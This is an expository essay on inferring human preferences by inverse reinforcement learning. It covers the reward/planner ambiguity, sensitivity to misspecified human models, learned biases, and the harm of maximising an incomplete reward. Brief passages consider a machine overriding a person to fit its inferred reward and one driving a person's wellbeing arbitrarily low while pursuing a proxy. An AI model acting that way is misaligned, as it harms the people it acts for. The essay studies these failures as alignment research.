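A better version of the reply lets people decide which changes in themselves they accept. The forum poster wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but would mind very much if something in the brain gradually ended a parent's love for their children. A reward function over whole histories could include both attitudes. It would reflect the person's current judgement, which seems right for Bob.

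It is harder to accept for the music student. By her own account, she can't yet judge what the course is worth. If the machine goes by her present enjoyment, she should drop the course. To go by her future enjoyment, it has to assume that she will succeed.

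## Can behaviour alone separate what people want from the mistakes they make?

Even if a person's reward function never changed, an observer would still have to decide which of their actions express it and which are mistakes. Suppose a man buys a packet of cigarettes every morning. He may enjoy smoking more than he minds the risk to his health, or he may want to stop and fail every day. Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning choose between such explanations by assuming something about how people plan, for example that their errors are random. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could learn without such an assumption.

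### A planner and a reward

They model a person as a pair. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. The planner $p$ is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, short-sightedness and bias. If the man's policy is $\pi$, a pair fits him when

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the man's world works and what he would do in every situation, including ones that never arise, such as the price doubling or his daughter begging him to stop. Watching him in more environments would therefore give the observer no new information.

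Even so, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is. The man's behaviour is therefore consistent with his loving cigarettes, hating them or caring only about something unrelated.

Three of the pairs that fit are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, because they reproduce the behaviour without explaining it.

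| Planner | Reward for buying | Reward for not buying | What a machine maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: buys whatever the reward is | 0 | 0 | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Buy him cigarettes |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Keep cigarettes away from him |

With the indifferent planner, the man has no preferences and buys cigarettes by something like reflex. With the greedy planner, he gets exactly what he wants every morning and never makes a mistake. With the anti-greedy planner, everything he does is a mistake.

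Like the reward of +1 for staying in a job, the greedy pair simply rewards the behaviour it is meant to explain. An economist could test the job reward by offering leave, but no such test is possible for the greedy pair, because the man's policy already covers his response to every offer, and the reward is 1 for whatever that response would be.

The anti-greedy pair is a case of a more general problem. For any planner $p$, define an opposite planner by $-p(R) = p(-R)$. The two minus signs then cancel:

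$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A sensible account of the man might be that he likes nicotine, wants a long life and gives too little weight to the future. But he would do exactly the same things if he disliked nicotine, wanted to die early and planned perversely enough.

Bayes' theorem doesn't solve this problem. Suppose we think the man is equally likely to want to smoke or to want not to, and that he either does what he wants or does the opposite. If we are 95 per cent sure that he does what he wants, seeing him buy cigarettes makes us 95 per cent sure that he wants to smoke. If we are only 50 per cent sure, we learn nothing from the purchase about what he wants. In both cases, the probability that he wants to smoke is the one we assumed for his planner.

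### How much a machine could lose

Regret, in the technical sense, is the difference between the best expected return available and the return a policy actually gets:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) = V^*_R - V^\pi_R.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines whose reward signal may be corrupted. Whatever policy $\pi$ a machine follows, there is a reward function for which

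$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\geq\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi', R'} \text{Reg}(\pi', R').$$

The right-hand side is half the regret of the worst policy under the worst reward function for it. Suppose a machine has to decide once whether to bring the man cigarettes. Its largest possible regret is 2, which it has if it brings them when bringing them has a reward of −1 and not bringing them has a reward of 1. If it knows nothing about his reward function, either choice could lead to a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no policy can guarantee less.

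The bound again comes from comparing a reward function $R$ with its negative, $-R$. For any policy, the regret under $R$ plus the regret under $-R$ equals the gap between the best and worst possible results under $R$, because the policy's own value cancels. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half that gap.

This is a worst case rather than a forecast, because it gives equal weight to the possibilities that the man wants lung cancer and that he wants to be well. Nearly everyone would dismiss the first, but they would be relying on what they already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that a description of how things are doesn't imply how they ought to be without some further premise.

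### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When many theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. For example, infinitely many rules produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but most people expect 10 next. One might hope that the simplest pair of planner and reward is also the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Any pair that fits the man yields his policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. If those extra steps never cost more than $c$ bits, then

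$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\leq\; K(\text{simplest pair that fits}) + c.$$

They prove this, and also that a pair and its mirror image differ by at most $c$ bits.

The proofs depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity. In a language where the symbol "0" stands for the sensible account of the smoker, that account would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as swapping a sign or picking the action with the highest reward take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition, since picking the highest reward takes only a short loop. But there is no agreed general definition of a reasonable language, and one with a short built-in word for addiction would already contain a judgement about the smoker.

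Counting computing time as well as length still doesn't favour the sensible pair. The greedy planner seems slow because it has to repeat the calculation of what the man would do for every action it considers, but a programmer can add a shortcut that does the calculation only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture in which the man has no preferences on weekdays and always gets what he wants at weekends.

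So far, the argument shows only that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the simplest pair. Suppose the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and $c$ is 100, so the degenerate pairs take at most 1,000,100 bits, and each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If the sensible pair takes 1,010,000 bits, the degenerate pairs are overwhelmingly more probable. But if the sensible pair is itself the simplest, it could be up to 100 bits shorter than the degenerate pairs, enough to make it overwhelmingly more probable. The argument must therefore also show that the sensible pair is much longer than the simplest one.

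### The step without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann call this step a conjecture and give three reasons for it. One reason is that a sensible pair has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In an experiment on anchoring, the influence of irrelevant numbers on judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair would have to specify the exact size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

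They also argue that this information isn't already in the behaviour, because judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same actions. In a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, people disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer people's aims from their behaviour and haven't found one.

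None of this shows that the sensible pair is longer than the simplest pair. The man's behaviour is complicated too, so every pair that fits it must be long. If his behaviour really does come from goals and a planner, the shortest program for it might contain both, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they are made by adding to that program. Similarly, few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no help in finding the real laws just because one can describe the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event.

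The conjecture is still plausible, for a different reason. The shortest program for the man's behaviour might have dozens of parts, corresponding to habits, cravings, plans and his picture of himself. These parts would be very unlikely to divide neatly into what he wants and how he goes wrong. Someone would have to decide whether the craving belongs to the reward or to the planner, and the length of the program wouldn't settle that.

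In the paper's reviews, which NIPS (2018) published, one referee saw the same weak point. The referee called the complexity of the sensible pair a strong assumption that needed more rigorous support, but raised the score after being persuaded by the authors' reply. The referee also thought that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues and that the result about simplicity was the main contribution.

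### Unlimited data and the model of mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle. He thinks it is still far from solved.

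Christiano argues that accuracy, which usually makes a model better, isn't enough when the model is used to act for someone. A perfectly accurate model of the smoker would buy cigarettes every morning just as he does. To do better than him, a machine needs a model of his mistakes, which specifies the parts of his behaviour to discard. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". More data can't supply it, since the data don't show which actions were mistakes.

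He doubts that anyone can write such a model down, because people aren't rational agents with added noise. If there is a principled answer to what the brain optimises, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is looking for. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question wasn't well defined.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people come close to acting rationally and a simple model of error is roughly right. His example is driving from one place to another, and the success of Google Maps' route recommendations fits it well. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company.

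A machine that did have a model of mistakes would face another problem. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if it could change the man's behaviour, it would score higher by making him perfectly maximise whatever reward it had inferred. Their model cannot represent his interest in running his own life. If the inferred reward were wrong, the machine would override him with no benefit to him.

### Agreement, regret and the brain

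People tell wants from mistakes every day. According to *Three anchorings*, they very often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they have similar mental models of each other. For example, hardly anyone thinks the shoppers in the anchoring experiment wanted prices to match their social security numbers.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. If people share them, programmers could in principle build them into a machine. But they are hard to state, much as social skills seem simple to us but are very hard to program. People also agree less in cases like the smoker's, where some see a free choice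 and others an addiction.

Asking the smoker what he wants doesn't settle the question, because his answer is also behaviour, and his policy already includes it. If he says, "I wish I'd never started," he might mean it, or he might enjoy smoking and be saying what his doctor wants to hear. A normative assumption that expressions of regret are sincere would rule out the second explanation, but that assumption is more reasonable when he is talking to an old friend than when he is talking to his doctor. A rule about when to believe him would have to account for such differences, and the more of them it includes, the closer it comes to the complicated human judgement it was meant to replace.

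Looking inside the person might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house that loses only if her opponent Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob bets very confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet to compare hands, instead of folding. She may want his money and think he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. These motives give her exactly opposite rewards for this hand but lead to the same action.

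Now suppose Alice is a computer program and we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Unlike her action, the code seems to show what she wants, but only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. Neuroscience can still narrow the possibilities. A study of the smoker's brain might find that he craves cigarettes without enjoying them, as in the research on wanting and liking. A machine would then need a further assumption about whether to serve what he craves or what he enjoys.

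### Learning the planner

If researchers can't describe what mistakes people make, they might train a program to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) begins with the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and finishes late. A program that attributed this to a preference for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and might even delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

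The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the mirror image of a rational person also plans in the same way every time. They therefore tried two methods, each with an additional assumption. In the first, the program is given the person's rewards in some tasks, learns how the person plans from those tasks, and uses this to infer the rewards in others. In the second, the program is given no rewards. It starts with a model of a nearly rational planner, then adjusts the model and its estimates of the rewards together.

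They tested both on 12 simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of these people were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations or misjudged risks, and half of them also made random errors. A neural network served as the planner. To score a method, the researchers found the best plan for the reward it had inferred, then measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

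| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near rationality | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the theorem. The same program was also the best at predicting what people would do. For the perfectly rational person, it predicted 72 per cent of actions correctly in new grids, while the version that started near rationality predicted 64 per cent. The planner and rewards it had learned matched the behaviour well together, but the rewards were almost useless.

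The other results are encouraging but limited. Using a neural network as the planner was costly. For the perfectly rational person, Shah and colleagues got 98 per cent of the reward with an exact planner and about 87 per cent with a learned one. They concluded that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases, at least until such networks improve. (The exact planner was no general solution, since it got only about 9 per cent when the person made random errors.)

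Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid much of that difficulty by not modelling the planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples labelled with the correct reward. They prove that with enough examples the network does as well as the information in the behaviour allows, as long as the people it is later applied to behave like those in the examples. It scored close to the maximum on the tests Shah and colleagues designed.

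Both approaches that use known rewards need someone to supply the right ones. That is easy in a simulation, where the researchers chose the rewards. For the smoker, they might set up a game with cash prizes and assume that he wants to win, which is a fairly safe normative assumption. They would then have to assume that he makes the same kinds of mistake with cigarettes as in the game, but Shah and colleagues themselves doubt that people have the same biases in different kinds of task. People also change how they act as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on imperfect people assumes a fixed policy, which wouldn't suit a man who is gradually learning how to quit.

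### What would settle the matter

Predicting behaviour better wouldn't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Rawat and Rust describe an economic model of the Danish car market which implies that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off. If Denmark changed its taxes, sales figures could confirm that people bought the cars the model predicted, but they couldn't show whether someone who bought a larger car was better off or had made an expensive mistake.

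A proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture would show that simplicity fails as badly as they think, but it would need an exact definition of a sensible pair. They note that anyone who had such a definition would probably have solved the original problem already. Researchers also can't measure the complexity of the candidates directly, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general.

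Finding out how few normative assumptions are enough should be easier. Researchers could give a program a short list of agreed mistakes, such as anchoring, and records of what people do, then see which other choices it classes as mistakes. They could compare its answers with what people in several countries say about those choices after thinking them over. If a short list reproduced people's judgements about smoking or saving for retirement, the theorem would matter little in practice. If every area of life needed its own list, that would support Christiano's view that describing people's mistakes is as hard as describing their behaviour. The comparison would assume that people's considered judgements are the right standard, which no record of behaviour could confirm.

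## How much does it matter if the model of the human is wrong?

Researchers' models of human behavior will always be wrong in places. Better models should steadily give better results if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But if small errors can cause large ones, a good model may be no safer than a poor one.

### The doughnut shop on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who eats out three times. She ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. On her way to the café, she takes a longer route than necessary, avoiding a doughnut shop. Under Boltzmann rationality, she seems to prefer doughnuts. With $\beta = 1$, choosing doughnuts twice and the café once makes the inferred reward for doughnuts higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the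 detour counts as another error.

Evans and colleagues consider another explanation, hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward that is $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. The constant $k$ sets how impatient the person is. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then choose the $100 when day 30 arrives.

Suppose $k = 1$, a doughnut is worth 6 to her, and a meal at the café is worth 10 (the numbers are invented). The doughnut shop is five minutes away. The café is seven minutes away by the direct route, which passes the shop, and eight minutes away by the detour.

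| Option | Value when she sets out | Value at the door of the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut | 6/6 = 1.00 | 6 |
| Café by the direct route | 10/8 = 1.25 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| Café by the detour | 10/9 = 1.11 | |

If she is what economists call naive, she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, so she sets out for the café by the direct route and gives in at the shop. If she is sophisticated, she foresees that the direct route ends in a doughnut. She then compares 1.00 for the direct route with 1.11 for the detour, and takes the detour. With an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ for each minute, she would prefer the café at any distance whenever $10\gamma^2$ is more than 6, so she would have no temptation to avoid.

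Evans and colleagues wrote a program that weighs many combinations of rewards, beliefs, impatience and random error. After the three outings, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. They showed the same outings to 50 people, and 54 per cent agreed. This is weak support, because with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, people may have been evenly split.

In another experiment, 120 people first saw evidence that the person liked the café. They rated temptation as the best explanation both for giving in and for taking the detour. People who hadn't seen this evidence more often suggested a different preference or a false belief, for example that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it had closed. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation. But this agreement shows only that the program reasons as people do, and people could be wrong too.

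### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a human model are harmless given unlimited data. By their weaker standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policy as the true reward. Their stronger standard requires the two rewards to rank every policy in the same order.

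If a modeller assumes that people are perfectly rational, any error in that assumption can produce the wrong best policy and the wrong ranking of policies. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead still gives the right best policy as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. It gives the right ranking only if the person is Boltzmann rational, though the modeller can be wrong about $\beta$.

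A man likes curry best, then pasta, then soup. Because the soup counter is closest to his desk, he buys curry on 60 per cent of days, soup on 25 per cent and pasta on 15 per cent. The Boltzmann model correctly ranks curry first but wrongly ranks soup above pasta. A machine that uses this ranking to buy his lunch will choose correctly when there is curry, but will buy soup instead of pasta when there isn't. The model fails even the weaker standard for the naive woman at the doughnut shop, because the action she takes most often isn't the one with the highest total reward.

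Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the wrong reward if it uses the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, whether it models people with perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality or the maximum entropy model. In 2022, Skalse and Abate assumed that a small error in either would cause only a small error in the inferred reward. In 2024, they proved that this isn't guaranteed.

### When a tiny error is enough

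Suppose the woman of 58 who is deciding whether to leave her job has a discount factor of 0.979, but a modeller assumes it is 0.98. The modeller sees that she stays in her job and explains this with a reward of 5 for a year at work, 9,820 for leaving to give care and −982 for a year out of work. With a discount factor of 0.98, these rewards make staying worth 250 and leaving worth 235.1, the same as under the original rewards of 5, 20 and 2. With her real discount factor, they make staying worth 238 and leaving worth at least 324. A machine that used the inferred rewards with the correct discount factor would advise her to leave.

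The strange rewards are the original ones with very large shaping terms added. These terms cancel out over time only at the discount factor the modeller assumed. At any other discount factor, a small fraction of them remains, and if the terms are large enough, that fraction outweighs everything she cares about.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in opposite ways). They prove that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, nothing can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

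They prove the same for transition probabilities. Suppose the modeller believes a woman who is out of work has an 8 per cent chance of finding a job each year. A reward of 920 for finding one and −80 for not finding one average out to zero, so adding both to her reward function changes nothing. If the real chance is 9 per cent, the two additions raise her average reward for being out of work by 10 a year, which is more than her original reward for working.

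These proofs show what can go wrong, but they don't establish how often it does. Few modellers would accept a reward of 9,820 for leaving a job, and a prior that favours small rewards would make it very improbable. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true one. An implausible reward would be harder to notice among the 360 million parameters of the largest Google Maps model.

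They also prove that a slight error in the observed behaviour can lead to a reward function that ranks policies in almost the opposite order. This is less serious than it sounds, because the measure of error ignores how strong the preferences are. A man who very slightly prefers tea to coffee behaves almost exactly like a man who very slightly prefers coffee. If a machine confuses them, the measure counts this as the largest possible error, though the mistake would matter little to either man.

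### A correct model that still isn't enough

A modeller who knows exactly how someone discounts the future may still be unable to tell what a more patient version of that person would want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the example of a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, each one step after the last. Going home has a reward of 0. For a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth

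$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1,$$

so she wants to join and exercise. Once she has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she would rather go home. If she is naive, she buys the membership and never uses it. If she is sophisticated, she doesn't buy it. A third kind of person, whom Skalse and Abate call resolute, sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Even if we know that she is naive and that $k = 1$, her behaviour also fits a different reward function, in which buying the membership has a reward of 1, exercising −1 and the benefits 0. Under both functions, joining is worth 1 to her at the start, and exercising is worth −1 once she has joined. The Boltzmann version of the naive model even gives her choices the same probabilities under both. But without discounting, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth 14 under the first function and −1 under the second.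 She may want to be fit and keep failing to go, or she may like having a gym card and get no benefit from exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment that eventually ends. Even with unlimited data, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour generally does not determine which policy would be best under ordinary discounting. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to help people resist temptation, because it has to plan more patiently than they do.

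### Errors that stay in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they begin with a bad case of their own. They show that when actions can vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, for any set of observations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward the model gets badly wrong. They construct this person by changing the model's predictions only at the observed actions. A real person is unlikely to have biases that match the data so precisely.

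They then prove that the error stays in proportion under a condition called strong log-concavity. Let $\theta^*$ be the numbers that define the true reward function and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the policy the model assumes. Then

$$E\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right].$$

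The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the real ones and is zero when they are the same. The constant $c$ comes from the log-concavity condition. If a better model halves the divergence, the upper bound on the squared error halves too.

The condition is roughly that as a reward rises, an action that has become less likely can't become more likely again. Temptation can violate it. If the doughnut is worth 3 to the sophisticated woman, she takes the direct route, because the café is still worth 3.33 to her at the door of the shop. If the doughnut is worth 6, she takes the detour. At 7, she takes the direct route again, this time for the doughnut, which is worth 1.17 to her when she sets out. So the guarantee doesn't cover temptation, one of the best-known departures from rationality.

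The theorem can also be too loose to be useful. For decisions that affect the next thirty years, it allows almost any error. Hong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the divergence when the discount factor is wrong. With two actions, rewards of up to 20, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, this limit is about 1,333, while the divergence between an 80 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of buying a doughnut is 0.007.

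Their experiments are more reassuring. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then tried to infer the pad's position from the program's play. They started with a model of a nearly perfect player and gradually made it more human. As the model improved, the inferred position became more accurate, without any sudden large errors.

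The position of the pad is a single number, though, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data would identify one reward function. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is usually false. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the person's preferences the same. The two groups' results are compatible, because a wrong model of the human does limited damage when only one number is unknown but may do much more when every state can have its own reward. A person's values seem closer to the second case.

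### What irrational people reveal

A person's mistakes can make their values easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who had to merge into another lane and differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged in much the same way, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about how much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake.

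A program that knew how the drivers planned had to infer which of four possible reward functions they were following. After watching the far-sighted drivers, it gave the true reward function a typical probability of 25 per cent, the same as chance. After watching the short-sighted ones, it gave it 50 per cent. In a further test on small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality were more informative than perfect rationality at one or more strengths, though many strengths made inference worse.

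The benefit depends on the program having a good model of the irrationality. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality instead, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. It often still did better than with the Boltzmann model when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or one kind of short-sightedness when the simulated person had another.

This suggests that researchers should first find out which biases people have and estimate their exact size later. But Chan and colleagues knew the biases because they had programmed them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't work out which bias a real person has from behaviour alone.

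A large language model used in place of a theory of human mistakes can overestimate how rational people are, even though it learned from what people write. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu, Jiayi Geng and colleagues compared the predictions of several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the gamble with the higher average payout more often than they did. When the models inferred someone's preferences from that person's choices, however, their answers closely matched those of human judges.

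Both results make sense if people also overestimate how rational others are and the language models learned to do the same from them. Human judges would then be a poor standard for testing a program like the one by Evans and colleagues. The models are two years old, and newer ones may predict people better.

### Three attempts to relax the assumptions

Several papers from 2026 try to infer rewards from people who don't act optimally, or don't yet. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method that needs no theory of how people make mistakes. For each person, someone sets a limit on how far their behaviour could be from the best possible, and the method keeps every reward function consistent with all these limits.

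Suppose two people share a reward function in which the rewards for buying and not buying cigarettes add up to 1. The first person buys them, and we assume the reward for this choice is within 0.1 of the best available, so the reward for buying is at least 0.45. The second doesn't buy them, and we assume the reward for that choice is within 0.2 of the best, so the reward for buying is at most 0.6. The reward for buying is therefore between 0.45 and 0.6.

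Each new person can only narrow the range. The researchers prove that enough varied behaviour can recover the right set of reward functions even if nobody acts nearly optimally. In tests on small grids and on fine-tuning a language model, their method did better than the alternatives. But the proofs assume that the declared limits are true, which is in dispute for real smokers. If we declare only that buying cigarettes is within 1 of the best choice, we rule out nothing.

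*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, also from May, considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices eventually shrinks to zero, an observer can do almost as well by copying the viewer's latest choice. But the observer can't learn how much the viewer likes anything else. Someone who settles on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies to documentaries.

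If the viewer's choices instead approach Boltzmann rationality, an observer can recover the rewards themselves by counting. Suppose that after many evenings, 60 per cent of the films were thrillers, 30 per cent comedies and 10 per cent documentaries. With $\beta = 1$, the reward for a thriller is higher than for a comedy by $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the reward for a comedy is higher than for a documentary by $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The viewer's early experiments distort these figures less as the evenings add up. These results are theorems and use no data from real viewers. They also assume that the viewer already had a taste to discover, so they wouldn't apply to a student who comes to love classical music by studying it.

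Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present a method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that assumes a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. The method trains several planners on the same reward, each with a different horizon, then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. They tested it on data from 52 people who crossed simulated roads and 47 who overtook cars in a driving game.

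On episodes it hadn't seen, the program correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard method. For the drivers, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent. Measures based on the inferred horizons also correlated with how anxious and impulsive people said they were. This is good evidence that foresight varies with the situation. But the reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the better predictions seem to come from a better account of how people plan, with little change in what they appear to want.

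### Predicting a person and acting for one

A model can correctly predict what someone will do in familiar circumstances even if it is wrong about both the reward and the planning, as long as the two errors cancel out. A gym owner who wants to predict attendance can use either reward function for the woman who never goes. But a machine that decides whether to remind her about the gym needs the correct one.

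The errors may stop cancelling when we predict behaviour in new circumstances. If the gym made the benefits of exercise immediate, the first reward function predicts that the woman would start going, because $-16 + 30$ is 14. The second predicts that she would still go home. Errors about beliefs matter here too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves a related result about AI systems. Even if a system always chooses what it calculates to be best, and we can see how its choices turn out, its behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment, because different beliefs about causes can fit the same record.

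An error in $\beta$ multiplies all of a person's rewards by the same amount, so it is harmless when a machine acts for that person alone but matters when the machine acts for several people. Suppose two sisters want different holidays equally strongly, but one has a $\beta$ of 2 and the other a $\beta$ of 1. A machine that assumes a $\beta$ of 1 for both will estimate that the first sister's preference is twice as strong, and will choose her holiday because she is more consistent.

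Errors about discounting and temptation are the most dangerous for a machine that acts on someone's behalf, because they can make a person's mistake look like a preference. The machine can also mistake a preference for temptation, and so take doughnuts away from someone who simply likes them.

An experiment could test how quickly a machine's losses grow as its model of the human becomes less accurate. Researchers could pay people to play a game with known prizes, then infer the rewards from their play using discount factors that are deliberately slightly wrong. A machine would use the inferred rewards to play for them under new rules. If the money it lost rose steadily with the size of the error, the optimism of Hong and colleagues would be justified, at least for games. If changing the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.979 sometimes caused heavy losses, the worst cases of Skalse and Abate would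 be a practical problem. The researchers should repeat the test using reward functions with a few parameters and with thousands, since the two groups' results suggest that the number of parameters determines whether small errors cause heavy losses.

Researchers can't use cash prizes to learn what people want when they are tempted. They could instead let machines based on different human models order people's lunches for a month, then ask people which machine they would keep. The answer may depend on when people are asked. Someone who would keep a machine that orders healthy lunches if asked on Sunday evening might switch it off at the lunch counter on Monday.

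## What happens when an incomplete reward function is maximised?

A reward function can be right about everything it includes and still leave something out. King Midas really did want gold, but he starved because his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold made no exception for food. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a machine that maximises any incomplete reward function will eventually make a person worse off, with no limit to how much worse.

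### Income, health and friendship

Suppose a man asks a machine to improve his life, and its reward function counts his income and health but not his friendships. Each of the three has a level, and the levels can't add up to more than 6, because all three take time and energy. A level of $x$ is worth $10\,(1 - 2^{-x})$ to him, so each extra unit adds half as much as the one before. Friendship can fall below zero, since he can cheat his friends as well as neglect them. The numbers are invented.

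| Income | Health | Friendship | The machine's reward | What his life is worth to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 19.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −2 | 18.8 | −11.3 |
| 5 | 5 | −4 | 19.4 | −130.6 |

At first the machine helps, because he has plenty of friends but too little money and sleep. After the second row, he loses more in friendship than he gains from the machine's help. Between the last two rows, its reward rises by 0.6 and he loses 119.

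The theorem assumes that the person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute they care about, and that the machine's reward rises with each attribute it includes. A limit, $C(s) \le 0$, determines which combinations of attributes $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so giving up some of one always makes room for more of another. The main condition is that for every level of utility $u$, the set

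$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than $u$. If the machine then pushes its reward as high as it can go, the person's utility falls to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

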